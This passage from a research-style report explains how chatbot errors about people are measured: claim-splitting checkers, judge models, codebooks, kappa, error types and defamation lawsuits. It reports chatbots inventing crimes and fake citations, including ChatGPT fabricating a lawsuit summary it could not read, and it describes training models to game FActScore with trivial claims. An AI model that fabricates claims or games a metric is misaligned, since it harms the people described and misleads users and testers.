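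Fact-checkers' verdicts cover disputed claims that appear in no statistical table. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given. Without extra material, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives all six ratings equal weight. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90. The researchers concluded that models mainly lack the right information. But PolitiFact's ratings were also the answer key, so the high score shows only that models can work out PolitiFact's verdicts from its own reporting, not that those verdicts are right. Another fact-checker might give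 some of the same claims a neighbouring rating.

Some questions, such as why Velians left a region in the 1920s or what a Velian funeral custom means, need an answer from a historian or members of the group. Historians know the archives, and members know current practice and which names for the group are in use. Neither can settle every question, and a few volunteers from a minority can't speak for all its members.

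When experts disagree, a tester can still check what a chatbot says about the disagreement. If historians are divided over whether famine drove the Velians out, the tester may be unable to mark that claim true or false, but can mark "historians agree that famine drove the Velians out" as false.

### Asking the person described

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked 33 models for his biography and checked the answers against his own knowledge of his life (*MonperrusBench*, 2026). Thirteen models made no errors. Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, made at least ten.

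This method can settle claims that no public record covers. Grok 4 wrote that Monperrus was interested in photography. Monperrus knew this was false, whereas anyone else could only have marked it as unsupported. He could also tell that DeepSeek had credited him with a program written only by his former students, and that several models had invented names for his research group.

The results are hard to extend to other people because the sample is one person. Monperrus has published research under a name that he shares with nobody he knows of, and most people have left far less text online. He nevertheless argues that he is representative of ordinary people because he is not widely known. One man's biography also can't show whether models are less accurate about women or minorities.

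The ranking of models is also weak. Monperrus counted the errors in one answer from each model and didn't divide by the number of claims, although the longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest and made the most. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors and GPT-5.1 made two, a difference that could easily be chance.

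Nobody checked Monperrus's verdicts, though he had little reason to lie about the year of his doctorate. A politician asked about a fraud trial might have a strong reason to lie. A larger version of the study would need volunteers from many groups, and documents to support their answers about anything embarrassing.

### Deciding who belongs to which group

Testers must assign each person to a group before they can compare error rates for women and men, or for Black and white politicians. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, took the gender of Nobel and Oscar winners from historical records. They guessed the gender of company founders from first names, using US Social Security data, and labelled names missing from the data "unknown". Such guesses are probably least reliable for immigrants and foreigners, whose names are less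 common in American records, and the method cannot identify nonbinary people.

Race and sexuality are harder to check. Kronk found an ethnicity entry for only 1.2 percent of people in Wikidata and a sexual orientation entry for 0.23 percent. The missing entries do not appear to be random, because 75.5 percent of people with a recorded orientation were not heterosexual, compared with about 12 percent in the international surveys Kronk used as a baseline. Editors evidently seldom record that someone is straight. If a tester assumes that everyone without an entry is heterosexual, the share who are not heterosexual falls to 0.15 percent. Either way, a comparison between gay and straight politicians would rest on unreliable labels.

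The same problem arises when the chatbot makes the claim, for example that a senator is gay. The best reference is the senator's own public statement. Without one, the tester should count the claim as uncheckable, because relying on rumours, photographs or a surname would be guessing and might expose something private. The tester can still record that the chatbot made the claim without evidence.

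### Changed facts and the "uncheckable" label

Some claims look uncheckable only because the reference is out of date. If Torvan resigned last week, a chatbot with web search may report it correctly while a copy of Wikipedia saved last month contradicts it. Testers can avoid this by saving the reference on the day they collect the answers, or by asking about a fixed date. For example, Shafayat and colleagues asked for biographies of people who led their countries in 2015.

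Many testers use a third label for claims that remain unsettled. *ElementCheck* (2026) lets its judge model return "refute" only if a search result contradicts part of the claim and none supports that part. If the results conflict, or part of the claim can't be verified, the verdict is "not enough evidence". This rule prevents error rates like the 60 percent in the Torvan example for poorly documented people. It also means the tester doesn't have to take sides between experts or guess at someone's sexuality.

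If testers leave uncheckable claims out of the error rate, a model can invent details about obscure people without raising its error rate, as long as nobody has written about the subject. Uncheckable claims are likely to be most common for the groups that Wikipedia and official statistics cover least, so leaving these claims out could hide the worst errors about those groups. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the number of uncheckable claims for each group and looking up a sample of them in better sources, such as court records.

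## How is an answer split into claims and checked?

A chatbot's biography of a politician can contain 30 or 40 claims, and checking them by hand is slow. In 2023 Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check the claims. Most tests of long answers now use software that splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, retrieves evidence, checks whether the evidence supports the claim, and averages the results.

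### From a short biography to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes this about Ilka Torvan:

> Ilka Torvan was born in 1979 and entered parliament in 2011. Before that she taught chemistry. In 2016 a court convicted her of tax fraud.

A language model first lists the separate claims in the answer. Checking whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40 percent of the sentences in the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected mixed supported and unsupported information.

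The software then rewrites claims that make sense only in context. A search for "she taught chemistry" would find nothing useful, so the software changes it to "Ilka Torvan taught chemistry before she entered parliament in 2011". *TriQua* (2026) tests whether such rewriting has replaced pronouns, relative dates and comparisons wherever the answer makes clear what they refer to.

Rewriting can make a true claim fail the check. The new sentence about Torvan's teaching also includes the year she entered parliament, so it would fail if that year were wrong. *DnDScore* (2024) found that claims rewritten to stand alone repeated more of each other's information. In the *TriQua* comparison, claims extracted by *VERISCORE* were the easiest to understand alone, but they less often followed from the original answer.

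Outright mistakes in splitting seem rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Next, the software fetches passages about Torvan from the reference source and gives them to a judge model with each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
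|---|---|---|
| Torvan was born in 1979 | Parliamentary records agree | Supported |
| Torvan entered parliament in 2011 | Parliamentary records agree | Supported |
| Torvan taught chemistry before she entered parliament in 2011 | A newspaper profile agrees | Supported |
| A court convicted Torvan of tax fraud in 2016 | Court records list her as a witness | Not supported |

Three of the four claims have support, so the biography scores 75 percent. FActScore averages such scores over all the people for whom the model answered:

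> Score of one answer = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
>
> FActScore = sum of the answers' scores ÷ number of people for whom the model answered

If the chatbot gets nine of ten claims right about a second politician and declines to write about a third, its FActScore is (75 + 90) ÷ 2, or 82.5 percent, because refusals aren't counted. Pooling the claims would give 12 out of 14, about 86 percent, but FActScore weights each biography equally, whatever its length.

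Every claim within a biography also has equal weight, so an invented conviction lowers the score no more than a wrong birth year does. The score depends too on how finely the software splits the text. It could divide the conviction into three claims: that a court convicted Torvan, that the offence was tax fraud, and that this happened in 2016. Torvan's biography would then have three supported claims out of six and score 50 percent. Over many biographies, such differences can cancel out. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored one model's biographies at 54.0 percent with the original splitting instructions and 53.9 percent with instructions that produce smaller claims.

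### The first FActScore results

In the original test, a model called InstructGPT drafted the list of claims and freelancers corrected it. Freelancers then checked the claims, and could also mark them as irrelevant. When two freelancers checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of claims, depending on the chatbot.

| Chatbot in 2023 | People for whom it answered | Claims per biography | FActScore |
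|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 35 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity (with web search) | 90.7% | 41 | 71.5% |

The chatbots that received these scores are now obsolete, and OpenAI has withdrawn the version of InstructGPT that drafted the claims, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. *OpenFActScore* (2025) implements a version of the method with open models.

Min and colleagues also automated the method, and their experiments showed why a judge model needs evidence. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from memory, the score was 82.1 percent, almost double the 42.5 percent from human checkers. When ChatGPT was given passages from Wikipedia, the score fell to 47.6 percent.

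When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its remaining mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support. A judge based on the smaller model LLaMA was worse on individual claims, but for answers from InstructGPT and ChatGPT it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected, so its average was within 1.4 points of the human score. For Perplexity, its average was almost 10 points too low. A judge can therefore produce an accurate average while getting many individual claims wrong, which is acceptable for ranking chatbots but not for deciding whether a chatbot has libelled a particular person.

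In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) extended the method to biographies in 19 languages. They found that scores varied by language, especially between languages with many online texts and those with few. Some of that variation may come from the second group's shorter Wikipedia articles.

### Searching the web and reading the cited source

SAFE checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues released it in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers on many subjects. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a search query for each claim, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

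SAFE reads only snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows for each page. If the evidence about Torvan's trial were on page 40 of a court judgment, SAFE could miss it, and a true claim would look unsupported. An ambiguous snippet could also seem to confirm a false claim. Searching separately for every claim is expensive, so newer checkers such as *EAVer* (2026) group related claims and reuse the evidence.

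LongFact has also become too easy. Fan and colleagues report that the rate of false claims can fall to about 1 percent with GPT-5 models, even without web search. Their test, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, academic research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Chatbots must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. The judge first checks whether the source exists and matches the citation. It then downloads the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether the source supports the claim.

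One example is the claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim correctly cites a real paper about the test, but according to that paper, every question must have an answer that does not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it fails either check. Averaged over the four fields, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 60 percent without web search and 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode went from 54 to 38 percent. On the research questions, search cut citation failures by more than three-quarters for both models. Claims that the cited source did not support fell by about two-thirds for Claude but by less than a third for GPT-5.2:

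| Model, on research questions | Citation fails | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

These figures overstate how often the models' claims are false, because a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. The questions are also deliberately hard, and none is a request for a biography. But the two-part check would suit biographies well, since a chatbot could claim that Torvan was convicted and cite a real article about the trial that never mentions a conviction.

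### Bad answers with good scores

An answer can score well by stating the obvious or repeating itself. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Mistral model to write biographies full of uninformative claims, for example that a footballer is a professional player, and its FActScore rose from 54 to 83 percent. When they trained it to repeat easy facts in different words, it scored 78 percent.

The remedy is a filter that runs before the claims are checked. It removes any claim that another claim implies and gives each remaining claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability that the claim is true given only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person. "Torvan breathes" is almost certain for any living person, so its weight is close to zero, while "Torvan taught chemistry" is true of few people and weighs much more. With the filter, the scores of the uninformative biographies fell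 to 36 percent and those of the repetitive ones to 22 percent, while the scores of the ordinary biographies fell by only about 4 points.

Chatbots are unlikely to write like this unless developers train them to raise such a score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined one training method that rewarded every supported claim, whether or not it answered the question. The resulting model included irrelevant claims in 36 percent of its biographies. Across several training methods, leaving out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points.

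FActScore does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Its claims can all be true even though it leaves out the central event of her life.

LongFact penalises short answers with a measure called F1@K. Precision is the number of supported claims (S) divided by all claims (T), as in FActScore. Recall is S divided by a target number (K), up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

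> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With K set at 20, the four-claim biography of Torvan has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15, so its F1@K is 0.25. A biography with 18 supported claims out of 24 has the same precision but scores 0.82.

The choice of measure can change how models rank. When Bang and colleagues tested long answers with K set at 32, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.1 405B (65 versus 57 percent) but a lower F1@K (59 versus 62 percent).

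F1@K measures how much an answer says, but not whether it leaves out important facts. A biography that lists 20 minor prizes and mentions Torvan's trial, but omits that she was only a witness, would have perfect recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by extracting facts from retrieved documents, scoring their importance and checking whether the answer covers them.

Checking claims separately causes a different problem when people share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography by a Llama model that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is a swimmer's, and the death year is that of an American football figure. No such person existed, but the biography scores 100 percent because Wikipedia supports each claim.

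Chiang and Lee collected 500 names shared by several people on Wikipedia and gave models passages about the namesakes. They then changed the scoring so that all claims a reader would attribute to one person had to find support on that one person's page. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | Score when claims must fit one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
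| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore, but lower once combining facts about different people with the same name counted as an error. Both models are old, and the names were chosen to provoke this error, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current chatbots. Software that checks claims one by one can still miss the error, which could be serious if one of the people had a criminal record.

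True claims about one person can also mislead when they appear in the wrong order. Suppose Torvan left the housing committee in spring and the police began investigating it in summer. A biography that says "The police began investigating the committee, and Torvan resigned" suggests that the investigation drove her out. Splitting the sentence produces two true claims and discards the false order.

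Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers can detect events put in the wrong order. A model rewrote 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the events but changing their order. Random guessing would score the true version above the altered one half the time. FActScore did so 50.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o mini, which compared whole texts without splitting them into claims, did best at 64.2 percent. A checker that also verified the order of events outperformed the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 percent. The altered summaries were deliberate fabrications about fictional characters, so the test doesn't show how often chatbots make this mistake about real people.

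### How reliable is the judge model?

Recent judge models usually match human labels on short answers, but they can reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels for 1,853 answers to questions about common misconceptions and found 95.3 percent agreement. GPT-5 mini accepted 4 of the 873 wrong answers and rejected 83 of the 980 correct ones, typically because the correct answers were hedged or incomplete.

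Such a judge would make an accurate chatbot look much worse than it is. If a chatbot were wrong 5 percent of the time and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, the measured error rate would be about 13 percent. Testers who know how often their judge errs in each direction can correct for this statistically.

Automated judges do less well at deciding whether a source supports a claim than at checking citations. On more than 120 claims from ten answers, the HalluHard judge matched the consensus of two postgraduates on 97 percent of citations. On decisions about content, it matched them 88 percent of the time and SAFE 82 percent. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5 percent, so some of these claims were hard for people too.

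Some disagreements come from how strictly a judge applies the rules. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several recent models judged claims from AI search answers and agreed with one human annotator on 80 to 90 percent of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

Model labels are sometimes better than human ones. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model checked summaries that people had already labelled. Where the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, new human reviewers agreed with the models in 71 percent of cases in one dataset and 87 percent in another. But Gemini found many more hallucinations than GPT, so a tester who used only one of them could report a low or a high rate for the same summaries.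 Amatya and colleagues likewise found that changing the judge or the source of evidence changed scores more than any of the five training methods they compared did.

### Group differences that depend on the judge

A judge that is equally strict about everyone may shift all error rates without creating a false gap between groups, but one that is stricter about some groups could create such a gap. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, looked for such effects in medical advice. They generated questions from 518 simulated mental health patients, with 37 disorders and 48 writing styles. Only some questions stated the patient's gender or race.

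Three small models wrote 29,256 answers. Three models then evaluated the answers: Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and a version of Llama 3 that had also written some of them. A fourth, Mistral Nemo, evaluated them through several software agents that criticised each other's findings. The models made 684,000 evaluations in total, counting hallucinations and harmful omissions. The study defined a hallucination as a sentence that conflicted with medical literature or might harm a patient.

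The results differed significantly by gender, race or writing style for some combinations of answering and evaluating models but not for others. A researcher who used only one evaluator could therefore report a racial gap that would not appear if another model evaluated the same answers. The paper charts the error counts for each group but does not give the size of the gaps.

OLMo and Qwen contradicted each other most clearly on how often Llama advised patients with different writing styles to seek medical care. OLMo detected this advice more often in answers to patients who gave few details than to those who gave many. Qwen detected the opposite pattern in the same answers, and both differences were statistically significant.

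The evaluators also agreed poorly on three yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it recommended managing symptoms at home, seeing a doctor, or getting tests or a specialist referral. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.118, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On tests and referrals, each pair of evaluators gave the same label at least 96 percent of the time, mainly because nearly every label was "no". Llama's kappa with each of the other two was zero on this question. These figures measure agreement about treatment advice, not about errors.

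The study probably exaggerates the problem for current tests. Its evaluators were small models that worked from memory, and no clinician checked which of them was right. It also looked at the gender and race of the person asking, whereas a test of biographies would compare the people described. But a judge could be just as uneven when checking claims about politicians from different groups, especially if it had long articles about some and only a few lines about others.

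Liu and colleagues recommend using several evaluators and publishing how well they agree. For biographies, testers would also need people to check a sample of the verdicts for each group, because evaluators that agree could all be making the same mistakes about Velians.

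## How do people classify the errors they find?

People who check a chatbot's claims, or a judge model's verdicts on them, have to label each error by type. One person might call the claim about Ilka Torvan's committee post false, while another calls it outdated. To keep labels consistent, researchers write a *codebook*, which defines each label and gives rules for difficult cases.

### Coding by hand

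Researchers usually test a codebook before relying on it. Coders practise on answers that will not count in the results and compare their labels, and the researchers rewrite any rule that two people understood differently. Two coders then label the same answers independently. The researchers measure how well the labels match, and the coders discuss disagreements until they settle them or a third person decides.

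*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) classifies chatbots' answers about Russia's war in Ukraine as true, partially true, false or "no response". In October 2023 four people each typed the same 28 questions into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, producing 336 replies. Two coders labelled each reply by comparing it with a correct answer that three of the researchers, specialists in Russian disinformation, had already agreed on. The coders also recorded whether the reply mentioned the Russian version of events and, if so, whether it said that version was false.

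On a sample that both people coded, their agreement was 0.78 on accuracy, 1 on whether a reply mentioned the Russian version and 0.96 on whether it rebutted that version. Agreement was probably lowest on accuracy because separating "partially true" from "false" takes more judgement than seeing whether a reply mentions Russia's position.

### Cohen's kappa

These three figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two coders label 100 claims from chatbot biographies:

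| | Coder B: true | Coder B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: true | 78 | 5 | 83 |
| Coder A: false | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 claims, so their raw agreement is 0.90. But each coder labels 83 percent of the claims true, and two people labeling at random in that proportion would also agree much of the time. Both would say "true" for 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.689 of the claims and "false" for 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.029, so chance agreement is 0.718.

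> Kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
>
> Kappa = (0.90 − 0.718) ÷ (1 − 0.718) = about 0.65

Correcting for chance matters most when false claims are rare. Suppose the coders label a more accurate chatbot's claims. Both call 90 claims true, and they disagree on the other ten, with each coder calling a different five false. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A reader who saw only the raw agreement couldn't tell that the coders hadn't agreed on a single error.

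When few claims are false, one or two labels can change kappa a great deal. Publishing the full table alongside kappa lets readers see how much the disputed claims matter. In the first example, the coders agreed that 12 claims were false and disagreed about another 10, so the error rate could be anywhere from 12 to 22 percent, depending on how they settle their disagreements.

Some researchers discard disputed items instead of settling them. For *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inserted errors into correct texts to train and test error-detecting software. Two annotators checked whether each error in the test set was of the intended type. Their raw agreement was 80.56 percent, which can't be compared with a kappa of 0.78. The researchers rewrote some of the items that failed and kept only those that both annotators approved. This is a sensible way to build a clean test, but a study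 of error rates that dropped disputed claims would lose many of its hardest cases.

Coders can also agree closely and still be wrong. Makhortykh and colleagues accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000 for the number of Russian soldiers killed by August 2023. They based this range on Western media reports and Ukrainian claims, and they acknowledge that there was no consensus on the number. The chatbots' figures ran from 34,000 to 300,000. Two coders could agree perfectly on which of these figures fell inside the range even if the range was wrong.

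### Refusals, doubts and added details

Codebooks differ in how they treat replies that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Suppose a user asks whether a court convicted Torvan of tax fraud, when in fact she was only a witness. Under three sets of published rules, coders would probably label four possible replies like this:

| Reply | NewsGuard | Makhortykh and colleagues | *HalluScore* |
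|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | Non-response | No response | No hallucination |
| Says yes, but expresses doubt | Misinformation | False | Error, but no hallucination |
| Says no, but gives the wrong year for the trial | Debunk | True | No hallucination, with the wrong year noted |
| Says yes | Misinformation | False | Hallucination |

Two of the four replies count as false under the first two sets of rules, but only one counts as a hallucination under the third. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate on *HalluScore*, a test of 827 questions in Arabic, by expressing doubt or declining to answer more often, without giving more correct answers.

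Smaller errors, such as the wrong year for a trial, are easy to miss. Makhortykh and colleagues compared only the main answer with the agreed one. The *HalluScore* annotators copied out any false detail in an otherwise correct answer, and found that most of these details were numbers or names, which make up much of any biography.

Combining labels can also make a result hard to interpret. Makhortykh and colleagues report that between 27 and 44 percent of replies, depending on the chatbot, differed from the experts' answers. These figures include partially true replies and a few non-responses as well as false replies, so they are higher than the share of replies that were false.

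More labels give more detail, but they are harder to apply. Xu and colleagues define 11 types of hallucination. Seven concern the user's instructions, a source document or the answer's internal consistency, and these include leaving out information the task required. The other four concern facts about the world. Giving Torvan the wrong birth year would be a *recall error*. Confusing her with another person, or reversing cause and effect, would be an *inference error*. An invented husband would be a *fabricated entity*, and an invented quotation that nobody could confirm or disprove would be a *fictional attribution*.

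The software that Xu and colleagues trained on these types scored only 36 for recall errors and 27 for inference errors, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. It often labelled such errors as correct text, mainly because it lacked the background knowledge to recognise them, and it also confused the two types with each other. Human coders without a good reference source would probably have similar trouble.

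None of these codebooks grades errors by how much harm they could do. A separate severity score would help, because a partly true claim can be more damaging than a completely false one. For example, the half-true claim "Torvan appeared at a tax fraud trial in 2016, where the court convicted her" could end her career, but a wrong birth year would hardly matter.

A label for true but misleading claims is also useful, but it needs a strict rule. Coders are more likely to agree on these cases if they have to name the missing fact that would change the reader's conclusion, for example that Torvan was at the trial as a witness.

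### Eight types of error about individuals

General codebooks do not distinguish between the ways in which a chatbot can misdescribe a person. Magnussen and Böhme propose eight types for this purpose, with examples drawn from reported cases and earlier research or invented for illustration (Alice is invented):

| Type | What goes wrong | False claim | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model invents information | A former student accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment | Turley has no connection with sexual harassment |
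| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it is wrong | A court convicted Brian Hood in an Australian bribery scandal | Hood was the whistleblower |
| Relation | Two parties have a real connection, but the model gives the wrong one | Celina Euchner is married to the rapper Kontra K | She interviewed him |
| Identity | The model confuses people with similar names | The actor Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn | The actor was born in Santa Ana, and the basketball player in Brooklyn |
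| Time | The date is wrong or the information is old | Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2019 | He played for Juventus |
| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama was born in Kenya | He was born in Hawaii |
| Context | The model moves information into the wrong setting | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from one of his songs |
| Inference | The model guesses from a person's traits, or passes moral judgement | Alice is a mother, because she is a woman | Alice is not a mother |

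ChatGPT supported its claim about Turley, an American law professor, by citing a *Washington Post* article dated 21 March 2018 that it had also invented. Magnussen and Böhme place the error about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, under the same type. ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer, but he has no connection with any murder.

A single answer can contain several types of error. For example, a chatbot falsely wrote that Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, faced an accusation of sexual harassment and had lost his committee posts. Vanel had called for another politician to resign over sexual harassment, so the chatbot had changed his role. It had also invented the loss of his committee posts.

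Coders can also disagree about how to classify a single error, as the case of Mark Walters shows. Walters is an American radio host who supports gun rights. ChatGPT told a journalist that he was the treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, and that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling from it. Walters never held that post, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025) notes that he was never a party to the lawsuit.

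Magnussen and Böhme class this as a relation error because Walters had received an award from the foundation. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports a closer connection: he was also its media spokesperson for the East Coast. "Relation" describes the false job title well, but not the embezzlement accusation, which was invented and threatened his reputation far more. Splitting the answer into claims would let coders give each part its own type, then calculate kappa separately for each type to see which definitions need more work.

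### What the types suggest about causes

The role errors probably come from how models learn. Bing Copilot described the journalist Martin Bernklau as a child abuser and a con man who defrauded widows, when he had in fact covered trials for those crimes. A court report usually prints the journalist's name near the charge, the confession and the sentence. A model that learns which words tend to occur together can connect the name with the crime without learning that the name is the author's. Bing Copilot could also have misread pages it found while searching.

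The same explanation fits Hood, whose name appears in coverage of a scandal he helped to expose, and Vanel, who spoke out about someone else's alleged misconduct. If it is correct, people whose work brings them close to crime are at particular risk, including judges, lawyers, campaigners and witnesses like Torvan. But nobody has shown that this happened in these cases, and Magnussen and Böhme say the causes of such errors are not fully understood. Researchers could test the explanation by asking chatbots about court reporters and sports reporters who have published similar numbers of articles, then comparing the false criminal claims about each group.

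The Walters case shows what can happen when a model has no document to work from. When the journalist, Fred Riehl, first pasted in parts of the legal complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from an American think tank. Riehl then gave it only a link. ChatGPT warned that it could not open the link and that the complaint was more recent than its training data, but after Riehl tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Because the lawsuit involved the foundation, the model may have named someone whom its training texts connected with the foundation.

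Other types of error suggest other causes. Identity errors can arise when people share a name, as in the biography that combined two men called Dick Hanley. Time errors can occur because the training text ends on a certain date or because the model ignores the dates in it. When a personal detail is missing, the model may fill the gap with a stereotype, such as the assumption that a woman has children. Privacy software can also introduce errors. Magnussen and Böhme cite experiments in which language models meant to obscure private information replaced it with plausible made-up details.

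How an error can be fixed depends on its cause. Magnussen and Böhme think that invented facts, wrong locations and outdated information are relatively easy to address, because developers can remove or suppress the bad information. Role errors are harder to address. Bernklau's articles, for example, were correct, so deleting them would remove good journalism from the training data.

### What happened in court

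Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, in apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory chatbot output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Dori's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had acted with "actual malice", which American law requires a public figure to prove. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

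Riehl was unusually well informed. He sat on the foundation's board, already knew about the lawsuit and established within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong. Someone who had never heard of Walters and received no warning might have believed it. The ruling also does not affect how a coder should label the claim, which was false whether or not OpenAI was liable for it.

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google. *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Leonard, 2026) reports that he sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he later dropped the case. Magnussen and Böhme list two other claims a chatbot made about him: that he denied the Holocaust and that he was unfit to raise his children. He had not denied the Holocaust, and they class the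 claim about his children as an inference.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), and the case is still open. Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI products, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the Capitol riot and that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says all 22 are invented, and Google does not contend that any are true. The ruling doesn't establish that Google's products produced the statements, because the judge had to accept his allegations at this stage.

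Google said the lawsuit mostly concerned hallucinations that it had addressed in 2023 in Bard, its earlier chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But the 22 statements in the complaint are all dated between August and October 2025, well after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, but that number came from Google's AI, and Google argues that it is unreliable. Adams allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the number was correct. Researchers should confirm such a figure with server records before using it, because chatbots can generate false user counts as well as false criminal records.

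Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 and dropped the plan in 2024. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority about the claim against Holmen.

A German ruling in 2026 was less favourable to an AI company than the Walters decision. A Bavarian court held Google responsible for false statements about publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the court reasoned that the summaries make new statements instead of merely listing links. The case concerned companies rather than individuals.

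### Few cases and no frequencies

To build their list of error types, Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents, noyb's complaints, and legal and technical publications. They found few documented cases, so they added kinds of error that other researchers had observed in language models. They began with five types and extended the list to eight after discussions with experts. They say more types may exist, and they have not published any test of whether independent coders would classify the same errors the same way.

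Many of the cases came to light because someone complained to a company, a regulator or a court. People are much more likely to complain about an invented murder than about a wrong birthplace, and they may not complain at all about being credited with an extra prize. Criminal accusations may therefore make up a far larger share of the documented cases than of chatbots' errors in general. People also cannot complain about errors they never learn of, and Magnussen and Böhme believe that many more incidents go unreported.

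The collection shows that each kind of serious error can happen, but not how often. Measuring the frequency would require sampling answers about many people, including people who have never complained, and counting the correct claims as well as the false ones.

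## How is an error rate calculated?

Once testers have labelled a chatbot's answers about everyone in such a sample, they have to decide what to divide the number of errors by. That decision can change which of two chatbots looks more accurate.

### Five error rates from the same answers

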